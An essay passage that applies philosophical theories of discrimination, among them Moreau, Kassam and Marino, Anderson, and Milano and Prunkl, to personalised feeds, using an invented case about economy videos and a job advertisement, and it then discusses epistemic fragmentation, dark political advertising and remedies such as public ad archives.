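Suppose the profile is meant to pick out style viewers who don't want economy videos. It correctly picks out C of the A viewers who don't want them, and mistakenly picks out D of the B viewers who do. The weight β depends on what is at stake, and is lower when mistakenly picking out viewers who want economy videos matters more.

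If A is 100, C is 80, B is 50 and D is 20, then with β at 1 the index is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Suppose a profile with the same figures decides who doesn't see the job advertisement. Wrongly withholding a job is more serious, so let β be 0.25. The index falls to 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 because the mistakes do more harm, even though the profile makes the same number of them.

These values of β are illustrative, and the index has no agreed pass mark. The view's main weakness is that people will disagree about which burdens are reasonable. Hinsch accepts this and concludes that, beyond basic rights, elected legislatures rather than courts should settle most of these questions. Most people would probably find the videos missing from Rosa's feed a reasonable trade for one that suits her, but few would find it reasonable for women to hear about fewer jobs so that a bank can pay less for each click.

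### Several wrongs at once

The Canadian philosopher Sophia Moreau doubts that a single explanation fits every case. In *Faces of Inequality*, she distinguishes the broad question of when it is wrong to treat people differently because of their traits from a narrower question about failing to treat them as equals. She expands on the narrower question in *Discrimination Subordination And Deliberative Freedom* (2020), a reply to her critics. On her account, a policy can fail to treat people as equals in three ways. It can treat some people as inferior by keeping their group in a lower social position. It can deny someone a deliberative freedom, roughly the freedom to make decisions about her life without other people's assumptions getting in the way. Or it can leave people without a basic good, something they need to be, and be seen as, equals.

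Moreau's view also fits discrimination that nobody intended. She describes policies that suit one group's needs while appearing to suit everyone's, such as university meetings from four to six in the afternoon. The custom began when nearly all professors were men who didn't have to look after children, and it later forced many women to leave early. Similarly, Canada's Mounted Police once required officers to wear a Stetson, which excluded Sikhs who wore turbans. Moreau argues that indirect discrimination can be a form of negligence. On this view, good intentions wouldn't excuse a platform that never checked which users were missing out.

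By Moreau's standards, Rosa's complaint about the videos is weak. She can still take part in society as an equal if she gets economic news from the radio. Her freedom to make her own decisions may suffer a little, since the feed limits what she thinks about without her consent. The job advertisement gives her a stronger complaint on all three counts. Paid work is a plausible basic good, she can't consider a vacancy she never hears about, and excluding women from well-paid jobs helps keep them in a lower position.

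Some critics doubt that these wrongs are distinct. Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, discusses one of Moreau's main examples, the lack of safe drinking water on Indigenous reserves in Canada. Everyone has a right to safe water, but Hellman suggests that the failure to provide it on reserves is discriminatory because of the message it sends about Indigenous people, which would make it a case of demeaning them. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, argues that deliberative freedom isn't a separate ground for objecting to discrimination, and that Moreau never explains when and why social subordination is wrong. Beeghly has the opposite worry and argues for a more radical pluralism.

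Moreau replies that the lack of water matters mainly because of how it affects people. Indigenous women, for instance, can't fulfil their cultural role as keepers of the water. She adds that indirectly discriminatory policies often send no demeaning message, and that different wrongs call for different remedies.

Her point about remedies is useful for feeds. If the problem is that women lack a basic good, the platform should show them the vacancies. If the problem is that they lack the freedom to decide for themselves, giving them more control may be enough. If the feed helps to keep women in a lower social position, making either change to one woman's feed won't solve the problem.

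### Adding to an existing hierarchy

Structural theories focus on that last possibility. Kassam and Marino argue that using an algorithm is racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in a way that adds to racial stratification, meaning the unequal power and wealth of racial groups. They limit their argument to race in the United States, so applying it to Rosa means extending it to women.

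Unlike most of the other theories, this theory treats groups differently depending on how disadvantaged they already are. If women got 40 videos about the economy and men got 20, the gap would be the same size but wouldn't add to women's disadvantage.

On this view, unequal feeds can be wrong even when the predictions behind them are accurate. Kassam and Marino point out that if a company promotes Black employees less often because of racism, an algorithm trained on its records may correctly predict that they will be promoted less often. Using that prediction in hiring keeps the pattern going. Similarly, women might click less on economy videos because most of the presenters address men. A platform that correctly predicted this and showed women fewer of these videos would help to keep their clicks low.

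The job advertisement fails this test fairly clearly, since it mostly reaches the group that already has more chances of well-paid work. To show that the videos also fail, a critic would need evidence that seeing fewer of them affects women's pay, savings or political influence.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq has made a related proposal for courts, which use algorithms to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Some Black defendants would have a higher risk threshold than white ones, to reflect the greater damage that imprisonment does to Black communities. Hellman objects that we can't generally make up for treating some members of a group unfairly by benefiting other members. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness between individuals may not be the central value in opposing racism.

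That explains why they look at groups, but it doesn't address the individual's loss. If a platform wrongly kept a job advertisement from Rosa, showing more advertisements to other women wouldn't make up for it. The structural test therefore seems better as an addition to the other theories than a replacement for them.

A company might also say that its job is to serve its shareholders, not to reform society. Kassam and Marino answer that managers should still act morally, whatever they owe shareholders. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much a company must spend to avoid adding to an inequality it didn't create.

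### The case for personalising

A defender of the platform could say that Rosa's feed is doing its job by offering her videos she is likely to enjoy, and that giving every woman more economic news to make the averages match would put a statistic ahead of what women want. If Rosa dislikes videos about interest rates, it would be patronising to insist that she watch them for the sake of equality.

A single feed for everyone could also treat minorities worse. Suppose a tenth of a platform's users speak Tamil at home. They click on 40% of the Tamil videos they see and 10% of the English ones. Everyone else clicks on 30% of the English videos and none of the Tamil ones. The average click rate across all users is then 28% for English videos and 4% for Tamil videos, so a single feed ranked by popularity would put every English video first. Personalising the feed gives Tamil speakers the videos they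 prefer and takes nothing from anyone else, so going back to a single feed would be levelling down.

Moreau's examples support this defence because they show that treating everyone identically can put a minority at a disadvantage. A single popular feed, like a meeting at four in the afternoon, looks neutral but suits the majority. Anyone who objects to Rosa's feed therefore has to avoid recommending something worse.

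But the defence doesn't justify every kind of personalisation, because platforms have options besides the present feed and one feed for everybody. The Tamil speakers could choose their language from a menu, so the platform could serve them without inferring anything from their behaviour. A platform could also personalise entertainment while making sure job vacancies reach women and men evenly.

Clicks are also an imperfect guide to what people want, since they partly reflect what the platform chose to show. Rosa might have different preferences if anyone had ever made economy videos with her in mind. Her preferences are still her own, but this possibility makes "women don't click on these videos" a weaker reason for never offering the videos to women.

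The defence assumes that personalisation serves the user, so it is weakest for the job advertisement. Personalisation there mainly serves the bank, which wants cheap clicks, and the platform, which sells them. A woman who would have liked the job gains nothing from not hearing about it.

### When does choice answer the complaint?

Consent can affect whether an unequal feed is wrong. Hinsch describes wrongful discrimination as imposing harmful burdens without prior consent or an expectation of mutual benefit. If Rosa has moved a slider to see less about the economy, knowing what it does and how to move it back, she has little reason to complain when the platform shows her less. The loss is small and reversible, and it falls on her.

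Accepting the terms of service when she joined wouldn't be enough. She knew then that the feed would respond to her tastes, but not that watching style videos would mean seeing less economic news. Controls that are hard to find or don't last, like the ones a Dutch court ordered Meta to fix, aren't much better. If women have to search through the settings for something men get automatically, the inequality remains, although it is easier to escape.

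Rosa's consent to a personalised feed is a poor answer to the complaint about the job, because agreeing to the feed doesn't mean agreeing to miss a vacancy she doesn't know exists. She can't correct the mistake either, because she has no reason to suspect one. If she chose not to see any job advertisements, the platform could rely on that choice.

Rosa's choices also affect other people, because the system uses her clicks and settings to predict what similar users will want. If many women choose to see fewer economy videos, the system may also show fewer to a woman who joined yesterday and hasn't chosen anything. Rosa's consent to a narrower feed for herself doesn't extend to that new user.

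Some of the theories give consent less weight than others. For Eidelson, an informed choice nearly settles whether Rosa's feed is acceptable, since respecting her as an individual means respecting what she decides. Reinhardt notes that people can get so used to demeaning distinctions that they stop seeing them as wrong, so Rosa's contentment wouldn't prove that her feed was acceptable. On a structural view, thousands of free choices can still add up to a system that keeps women in a weaker position. That would be a reason to change the system, but not a reason to blame the women for their choices.

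### How the verdicts compare

Lack of intent alone does not excuse the platform under any of the theories. The job advertisement is also harder to defend than the videos under all of them, though for different reasons. The verdicts in the table apply to the invented case, and several would change if the facts were different.

| Theory | What decides the case | Fewer economy videos | Fewer views of the job advertisement |
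|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, Reinhardt | Whether the treatment demeans women in its social context | Probably not wrong | Probably wrong, at least once the pattern is known |
| Eidelson | Whether the platform gives Rosa's own choices reasonable weight | Wrong only if it ignores them | Wrong unless it takes much more care |
| Lippert-Rasmussen, Thomsen | Whether it causes harm | Slightly bad at most | Bad if women lose more than men would, or if it causes wider harm |
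| Hinsch | Whether the benefits justify the burdens | Probably acceptable | Probably wrong if the practice is common |
| Moreau | Whether women lose status, freedom or a basic good | Weak complaint | Strong complaint |
| Kassam and Marino, extended to women | Whether it adds to an existing hierarchy | Depends on evidence of lasting effects | Wrong |

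## Can separating audiences wrong people when nobody's feed is worse?

Paul watches cars and crime news, Rosa prefers style and arts news, and their feeds have no videos in common. Suppose their feeds are equally good. Both enjoy what they see, hear about jobs they might want, and get plenty of reliable news. Suppose the same is true of men and women across the platform. Most of the theories in the previous section require that the platform has treated somebody worse, and here it hasn't. Anyone who still objects has to show that separating the two audiences is wrong in itself, or that it does damage we can't see by judging each feed alone.

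### The comparison with segregation

Defenders of racial segregation in the United States also said that separate could be equal. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to separation as well as to unequal resources. Krishnamurthy writes in *Anderson on Democratic Ideals and Racial Integration* that Anderson sees integration as a core democratic ideal because it fosters collective intelligence, accountability and equality. In a lecture covered in University Times' *CRSP lecturer*, Anderson gave the example of knowing what it is like to wonder whether your landlord is about to evict you. People who have never been in that position can learn this only through contact with people who have.

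Suppose a platform separates landlords from tenants, and both groups are happy with their feeds. The landlords may then vote on rent laws without ever having heard a tenant describe an eviction. This suggests that separating audiences can wrong the tenants through what is missing from the landlords' feeds.

Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, calls for integration as a way of treating people fairly as sources of knowledge. Schlüter (2021), in *Resisting Epistemic Injustices*, explains why Anderson thinks segregation prevents this. Segregation keeps disadvantaged groups from getting the schooling and acquiring the accents that make listeners believe a speaker. People also tend to trust members of their own group more, and those who spend time together come to interpret events in the same way, which makes outsiders harder for them to understand.

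Only the point about interpretation applies easily to feeds. If Paul and Rosa had watched different accounts of every strike for ten years, they might struggle to discuss one with each other. But people don't get degrees from a video feed, and Paul can't favour his own group if he doesn't know whom the system has grouped him with. Anderson's argument also depends on separation that follows existing inequalities, such as the one between landlords and tenants. If a feed separated cat owners from dog owners, they might understand each other less, but neither group would have power over the other.

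Feeds are also much less coercive than segregation. Nobody stops Rosa from searching for engine clips or leaving the platform, and she may work at the desk next to Paul's. Ranking doesn't always separate people either. On Twitter in 2023, it made the feeds of left-wing and right-wing users more alike. But feeds are more worrying in one way, because Paul and Rosa may never find out that their feeds differ, whereas Black Americans knew about segregation and could organise against it.

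### What people can't see about each other

Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues call this lack of shared context epistemic fragmentation (*Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, 2021). Readers of a printed newspaper know that they all see the same advertisements, but readers of the online edition can't assume this, because the site may choose different ones for each of them. This differs from a filter bubble, since Rosa could see a wide variety of advertisements and still have no idea what Paul sees.

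Separating audiences matters because the people who report a harmful advertisement are often not the ones it would harm. A financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report an advertisement that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. Targeting can keep the adviser and the teacher from seeing these advertisements. An advertisement that uses a sexist stereotype to sell a car may draw no complaints if it reaches only people who agree with the stereotype.

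Suppose one newspaper reader in 100 would recognise the tax scheme as a fraud and report it. If 10,000 readers see it, the regulator can expect 100 complaints. If the fraudster instead targets 10,000 people in debt, and only one in 10,000 of them would recognise and report it, the regulator can expect one complaint.

Fragmentation also prevents Paul and Rosa from checking the puzzle's assumption that their feeds are equally good. If officials counted an election correctly but behind locked doors, voters could reasonably complain even though the right candidate had won. Paul and Rosa have a similar but weaker complaint, since less depends on a feed than on an election. Their complaint is more about secrecy than separation, so the platform could answer it by publishing what different groups see, without changing the feeds.

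### Carmita Wood and the missing concept

Milano and Prunkl go further, arguing that fragmentation can prevent people from recognizing that they have a complaint. They draw on philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people can't make sense of an important part of their experience because their society lacks the concepts for it, and that lack reflects an unjust distribution of power.

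Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, an American woman who was sexually harassed before there was a name for it. Lin Farley, who worked at Cornell University, had been discussing unwanted sexual advances with the students in her seminar. By comparing their experiences, they saw a pattern and eventually coined the term "sexual harassment". Wood understood what had happened to her only after she talked to Farley.

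The argument about feeds runs as follows:

1. People form a concept for a new kind of wrong by comparing their experiences.
2. The rest of society has to take up the concept before it can change the rules.
3. Victims have to realise that the concept applies to them.
4. All of this depends on people being able to share and compare what happens to them.
5. Personalisation hides each user's experience from the others.
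6. It therefore makes injustices harder to name, publicise and recognise, especially for groups that already suffer most from them.

A woman whose feed contains only advertisements for low-paid jobs may know what sex discrimination is, but she has no reason to think it is happening to her. In 2015 Datta and colleagues needed an experiment to discover that Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs to users whose settings listed them as female.

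Talking to friends may not help much either. Suppose each person sees 20 job advertisements, and well-paid jobs make up 10% of those shown to men and 5% of those shown to women. A woman has a 36% chance of seeing no well-paid jobs, but a man also has a 12% chance. If she compares notes with one man, there is a 39% chance that she has seen at least as many well-paid jobs as he has. If 200 women and 200 men pooled their records, the women would be expected to have seen 200 well-paid jobs and the men 400, a gap far too large to blame on chance. A few conversations could reveal harassment because each incident was striking, but people need records from many users to find a skew in advertisements that hardly anyone remembers.

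Failures at the earlier steps are harder to show. Milano and Prunkl concede that people can often identify a missing concept only in retrospect. For the second step, they cite content moderation, where platforms write the categories of harmful content and the people affected have little say in changing them.

The conclusion about disadvantaged groups is less secure than the rest. Personalisation hides other people's feeds from everybody, including the rich and powerful. Milano and Prunkl infer that it harms marginalised groups more because these groups suffer most from algorithmic discrimination. This is plausible, but they don't measure the difference. People also still compare some of what they see. Black Netflix subscribers noticed a pattern in their posters by asking each other in public. And if Paul's and Rosa's feeds really are equally good, they have no hidden injustice to discover,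 though they have lost a way of finding out if that changes.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

Comparing feeds works only if people believe each other. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) separates two problems that writers about social media often treat as one. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear relevant voices because their sources leave them out, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, people have learned to distrust everyone outside. Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber is narrower than Sunstein's.

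Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics might hear about every new opera but not hear that the country is sliding into fascism. Each friend is a reliable source, but together they don't cover enough. A bubble can also make people overconfident. If Paul follows ten people because they share his view of a strike, their agreement gives him hardly any new evidence, but it may still make him more confident.

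Nguyen thinks bubbles are fairly fragile. If Rosa tells Paul about something his feed left out, he has no particular reason to doubt her. In an echo chamber, he would already have heard that people like Rosa are dishonest, and her report might only confirm that for him. Nguyen's main example comes from research on the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who constantly told listeners that the mainstream media were untrustworthy.

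A recommender system can create a bubble by leaving things out, but an echo chamber also needs someone to teach people to distrust the other side. Separating audiences is therefore more dangerous where a politician or broadcaster already encourages that distrust, because the audience rarely hears a reply. The harm is also harder to correct, since showing people the other side's posts can end a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber.

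### Advertisements that only their targets see

Suppose a party shows Paul an advertisement promising to cut fuel duty, and shows Rosa one promising to raise it to pay for buses. Each promise suits the person who sees it, and neither feed is worse. But the party can't keep both promises, and neither voter can catch the contradiction without seeing the other's feed. This is the clearest case in which people could have a complaint even though their feeds are equally good.

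Saunders (2020), in *Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process*, examines political advertisements that only their targets see. Dominic Cummings, who directed the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, wrote that the campaign put about 98% of its money into digital campaigning and that no report covered this spending. When journalists and opponents can't see an advertisement, they can't check or answer its claims.

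Contradictory promises also make it unclear what an election has decided. Saunders borrows a distinction from the political theorists Robert Goodin and Michael Saward between a mandate to rule and a mandate for a particular policy. If the party wins 52% of the vote, half of it from people who want lower fuel duty and half from people who want it higher, it has won the right to govern but can't claim that voters endorsed either policy. The philosopher Jennifer Saul thinks even the right to govern is in doubt if many people voted on that issue alone.

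But private campaigning isn't necessarily wrong. Saunders imagines a "Democracy 2.0" in which equally funded parties send honest, thoughtful information to each citizen privately, and everyone votes without public discussion. This still looks like a democracy, if not an ideal one. Saunders concludes that public discussion isn't strictly essential, but it matters a great deal in the real world, where parties mislead people and some have far more money than others.

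When candidates toured by train and voters read local newspapers, a politician could already say one thing in one town and the opposite in the next. Online targeting lets a party do this on a larger scale, using much more information about each voter. The party that makes the false promise is still the main wrongdoer, but the platform shares the blame if it sells the targeting and keeps the advertisements out of public view.

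### Is the deeper problem power?

Benn and Lazar think critics focus too much on what platforms do to individual users (*What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, 2021). They recommend looking at the social structures that result from billions of small interactions, and especially at who gains power. One of their examples is "stochastic manipulation", which is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour but has a large effect on the group.

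Suppose a campaign shows a million voters an advertisement that has a 1 in 200 chance of making each of them switch sides. Any given voter will almost certainly not switch, but about 5,000 will, which moves the margin between two candidates by 10,000 votes. Benn and Lazar object that this gives a few people so much influence over everyone else, though they don't think it gravely wrongs the individual voters.

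Separation helps the companies keep this power. One person's data is worth almost nothing, so users could bargain with a platform only as a group. Personalisation makes that harder by giving them fewer shared experiences to organise around, and companies encourage them to see every problem as a matter of individual settings and consent. People may also believe that platforms are manipulating their opponents, which makes honest debate difficult even if the manipulation doesn't work. Benn and Lazar call the result a crisis of legitimacy, because individual consent can't justify power over a whole society.

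This is a strong argument about platforms, but it applies less directly to separating audiences. A company that showed everyone the same feed would also have enormous power over public opinion, as national broadcasters did, though people could at least see how it used that power and discuss it. The remedy isn't obvious either. Benn and Lazar warn that forcing platforms to promote better information would give the same companies more power, and that giving governments access to everyone's digital lives would be worse.

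Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, describes a possible wrong that doesn't depend on comparing users. In one example, Alice sees many photos of friends at parties, becomes dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, and buys concert tickets from a well-timed advertisement. On this view, influence that predictably puts people's autonomy at risk is wrong if the company could have refrained, unless something else justifies it. Paul and Rosa could then both have a complaint, even if their feeds are equally good. But they would have the same complaint if their feeds were identical, so the separation isn't what wrongs them.

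### When separate spaces help

The Carmita Wood example can also support separation. Milano and Prunkl themselves say that women's groups were instrumental in identifying sexual harassment. Schlüter argues more generally, against Anderson, that oppressed people have long used separate spaces to question dominant ideas away from those with power over them. They can often describe an injustice in their own terms before the rest of society has words for it. Gay people, for example, could tell each other about their oppression long before "homophobia" became a common word.

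Debates about racial justice involve a similar disagreement. In *Integration, Community, and the Medical Model of Social Injustice*, Madva contrasts Anderson's emphasis on integration with the philosopher Tommie Shelby's approach, which leaves more room for building wealth and political power within Black communities.

Personalised feeds can help people find such communities. Milano and Prunkl accept that it has never been easier for members of a marginalised group with internet access to contact each other. Separation also keeps some people safer. Erickson (2024), in *Rethinking the filter bubble?*, reviews work on "protective filter bubbles" and suggests that they may benefit marginalised communities and people in countries with little press freedom. Strecker and colleagues quote a definition that covers protection from hate speech, discrimination, political persecution and distressing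 media in general. A more mixed feed could expose a gay teenager in a hostile town to more abuse.

These are good reasons not to force everyone to see the same things, but they don't justify every separation, because sorting people into a group doesn't create a community. Farley's students knew who was in the room and could talk to each other. Rosa doesn't know which users the system has grouped her with, and she can't bring them together. A community's ideas also have to reach people outside it eventually. If the term "sexual harassment" had stayed in one seminar, it wouldn't have changed workplace rules.

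People can sometimes learn from a feed which group they resemble. Brown discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The recommendations prompted her to ask whether she was bisexual, though they didn't settle the question. Brown argues that people learn about themselves partly from others, and that a recommender system may detect things their friends have missed.

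Users can also draw the wrong conclusion. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman who sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslims. She decides that she must be behaving like one, so she distances herself from her conservative relatives. But the system may be responding mainly to her address in a part of London where many Muslims live. House's experience shows that a personalised feed can give people the kind of comparison that Milano and Prunkl think they lack, though people also need to know what the system is comparing, as Farah's case shows.

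Another reply is that the shared public sphere never really existed. Nieman Lab says there is a strong argument that mainstream news only ever represented the concerns of white, middle-class men, yet nobody talks about the "filter bubble of the 1960s". This is a fair warning against nostalgia, but anyone could buy the newspaper and point out who was missing from it. To show that a feed leaves people out, a reader first has to find out what it shows everyone else.

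### How people could compare feeds again

Public archives of advertisements would deal with the fuel-duty case fairly directly, because journalists could search for a party's promises and compare them. An archive also has to record who saw each advertisement, so that people can find out whether a job was advertised mainly to men. When Milano and colleagues wrote, the major platforms already had archives but gave outside organisations no specific tools for reporting on how campaigns targeted different groups. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act included public, searchable archives with information about the groups that received each advertisement.

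Archives of advertisements don't cover ordinary posts, and a list of every public post wouldn't show who saw which. Data donation can provide that information. For its Citizen Browser project, the news organisation The Markup planned to pay a representative sample of internet users to install a custom browser that recorded what platforms showed them. Researchers could compare groups of users, as in the example with 200 women and 200 men. The records are sensitive because they could expose the people who most need a protective bubble. Publishing averages for large groups would be safer than publishing individual feeds.

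Platforms could calculate such averages themselves. Milano and colleagues suggest adapting conditional demographic disparity, a statistic that Wachter and others developed for detecting discrimination. For a job advertisement, the statistic would compare the share of women among people who didn't see the ad with their share among people who did, within groups of people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same qualifications. Someone would still have to decide which similarities are relevant, and treating an interest in car videos as relevant could hide much of the gap between men and women.

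A less technical idea is to make targeting less exact, so that each advertisement also reaches some people outside its intended audience. In the tax fraud example, if 5% of the 10,000 views went to randomly chosen people, the expected number of complaints would rise from one to about six. Milano and colleagues also consider limiting the share of targeted advertisements or banning them.

Explaining to users why they see an item is useful but can't replace these measures. An explanation of the advertisements in Rosa's feed won't reveal that she missed the job advertisement, or that other women did too. Brown proposes that platforms say what they mean by "users like you", which is more helpful. If Farah learned that the phrase meant people in her neighbourhood, she would have no reason to draw conclusions about her own behaviour.
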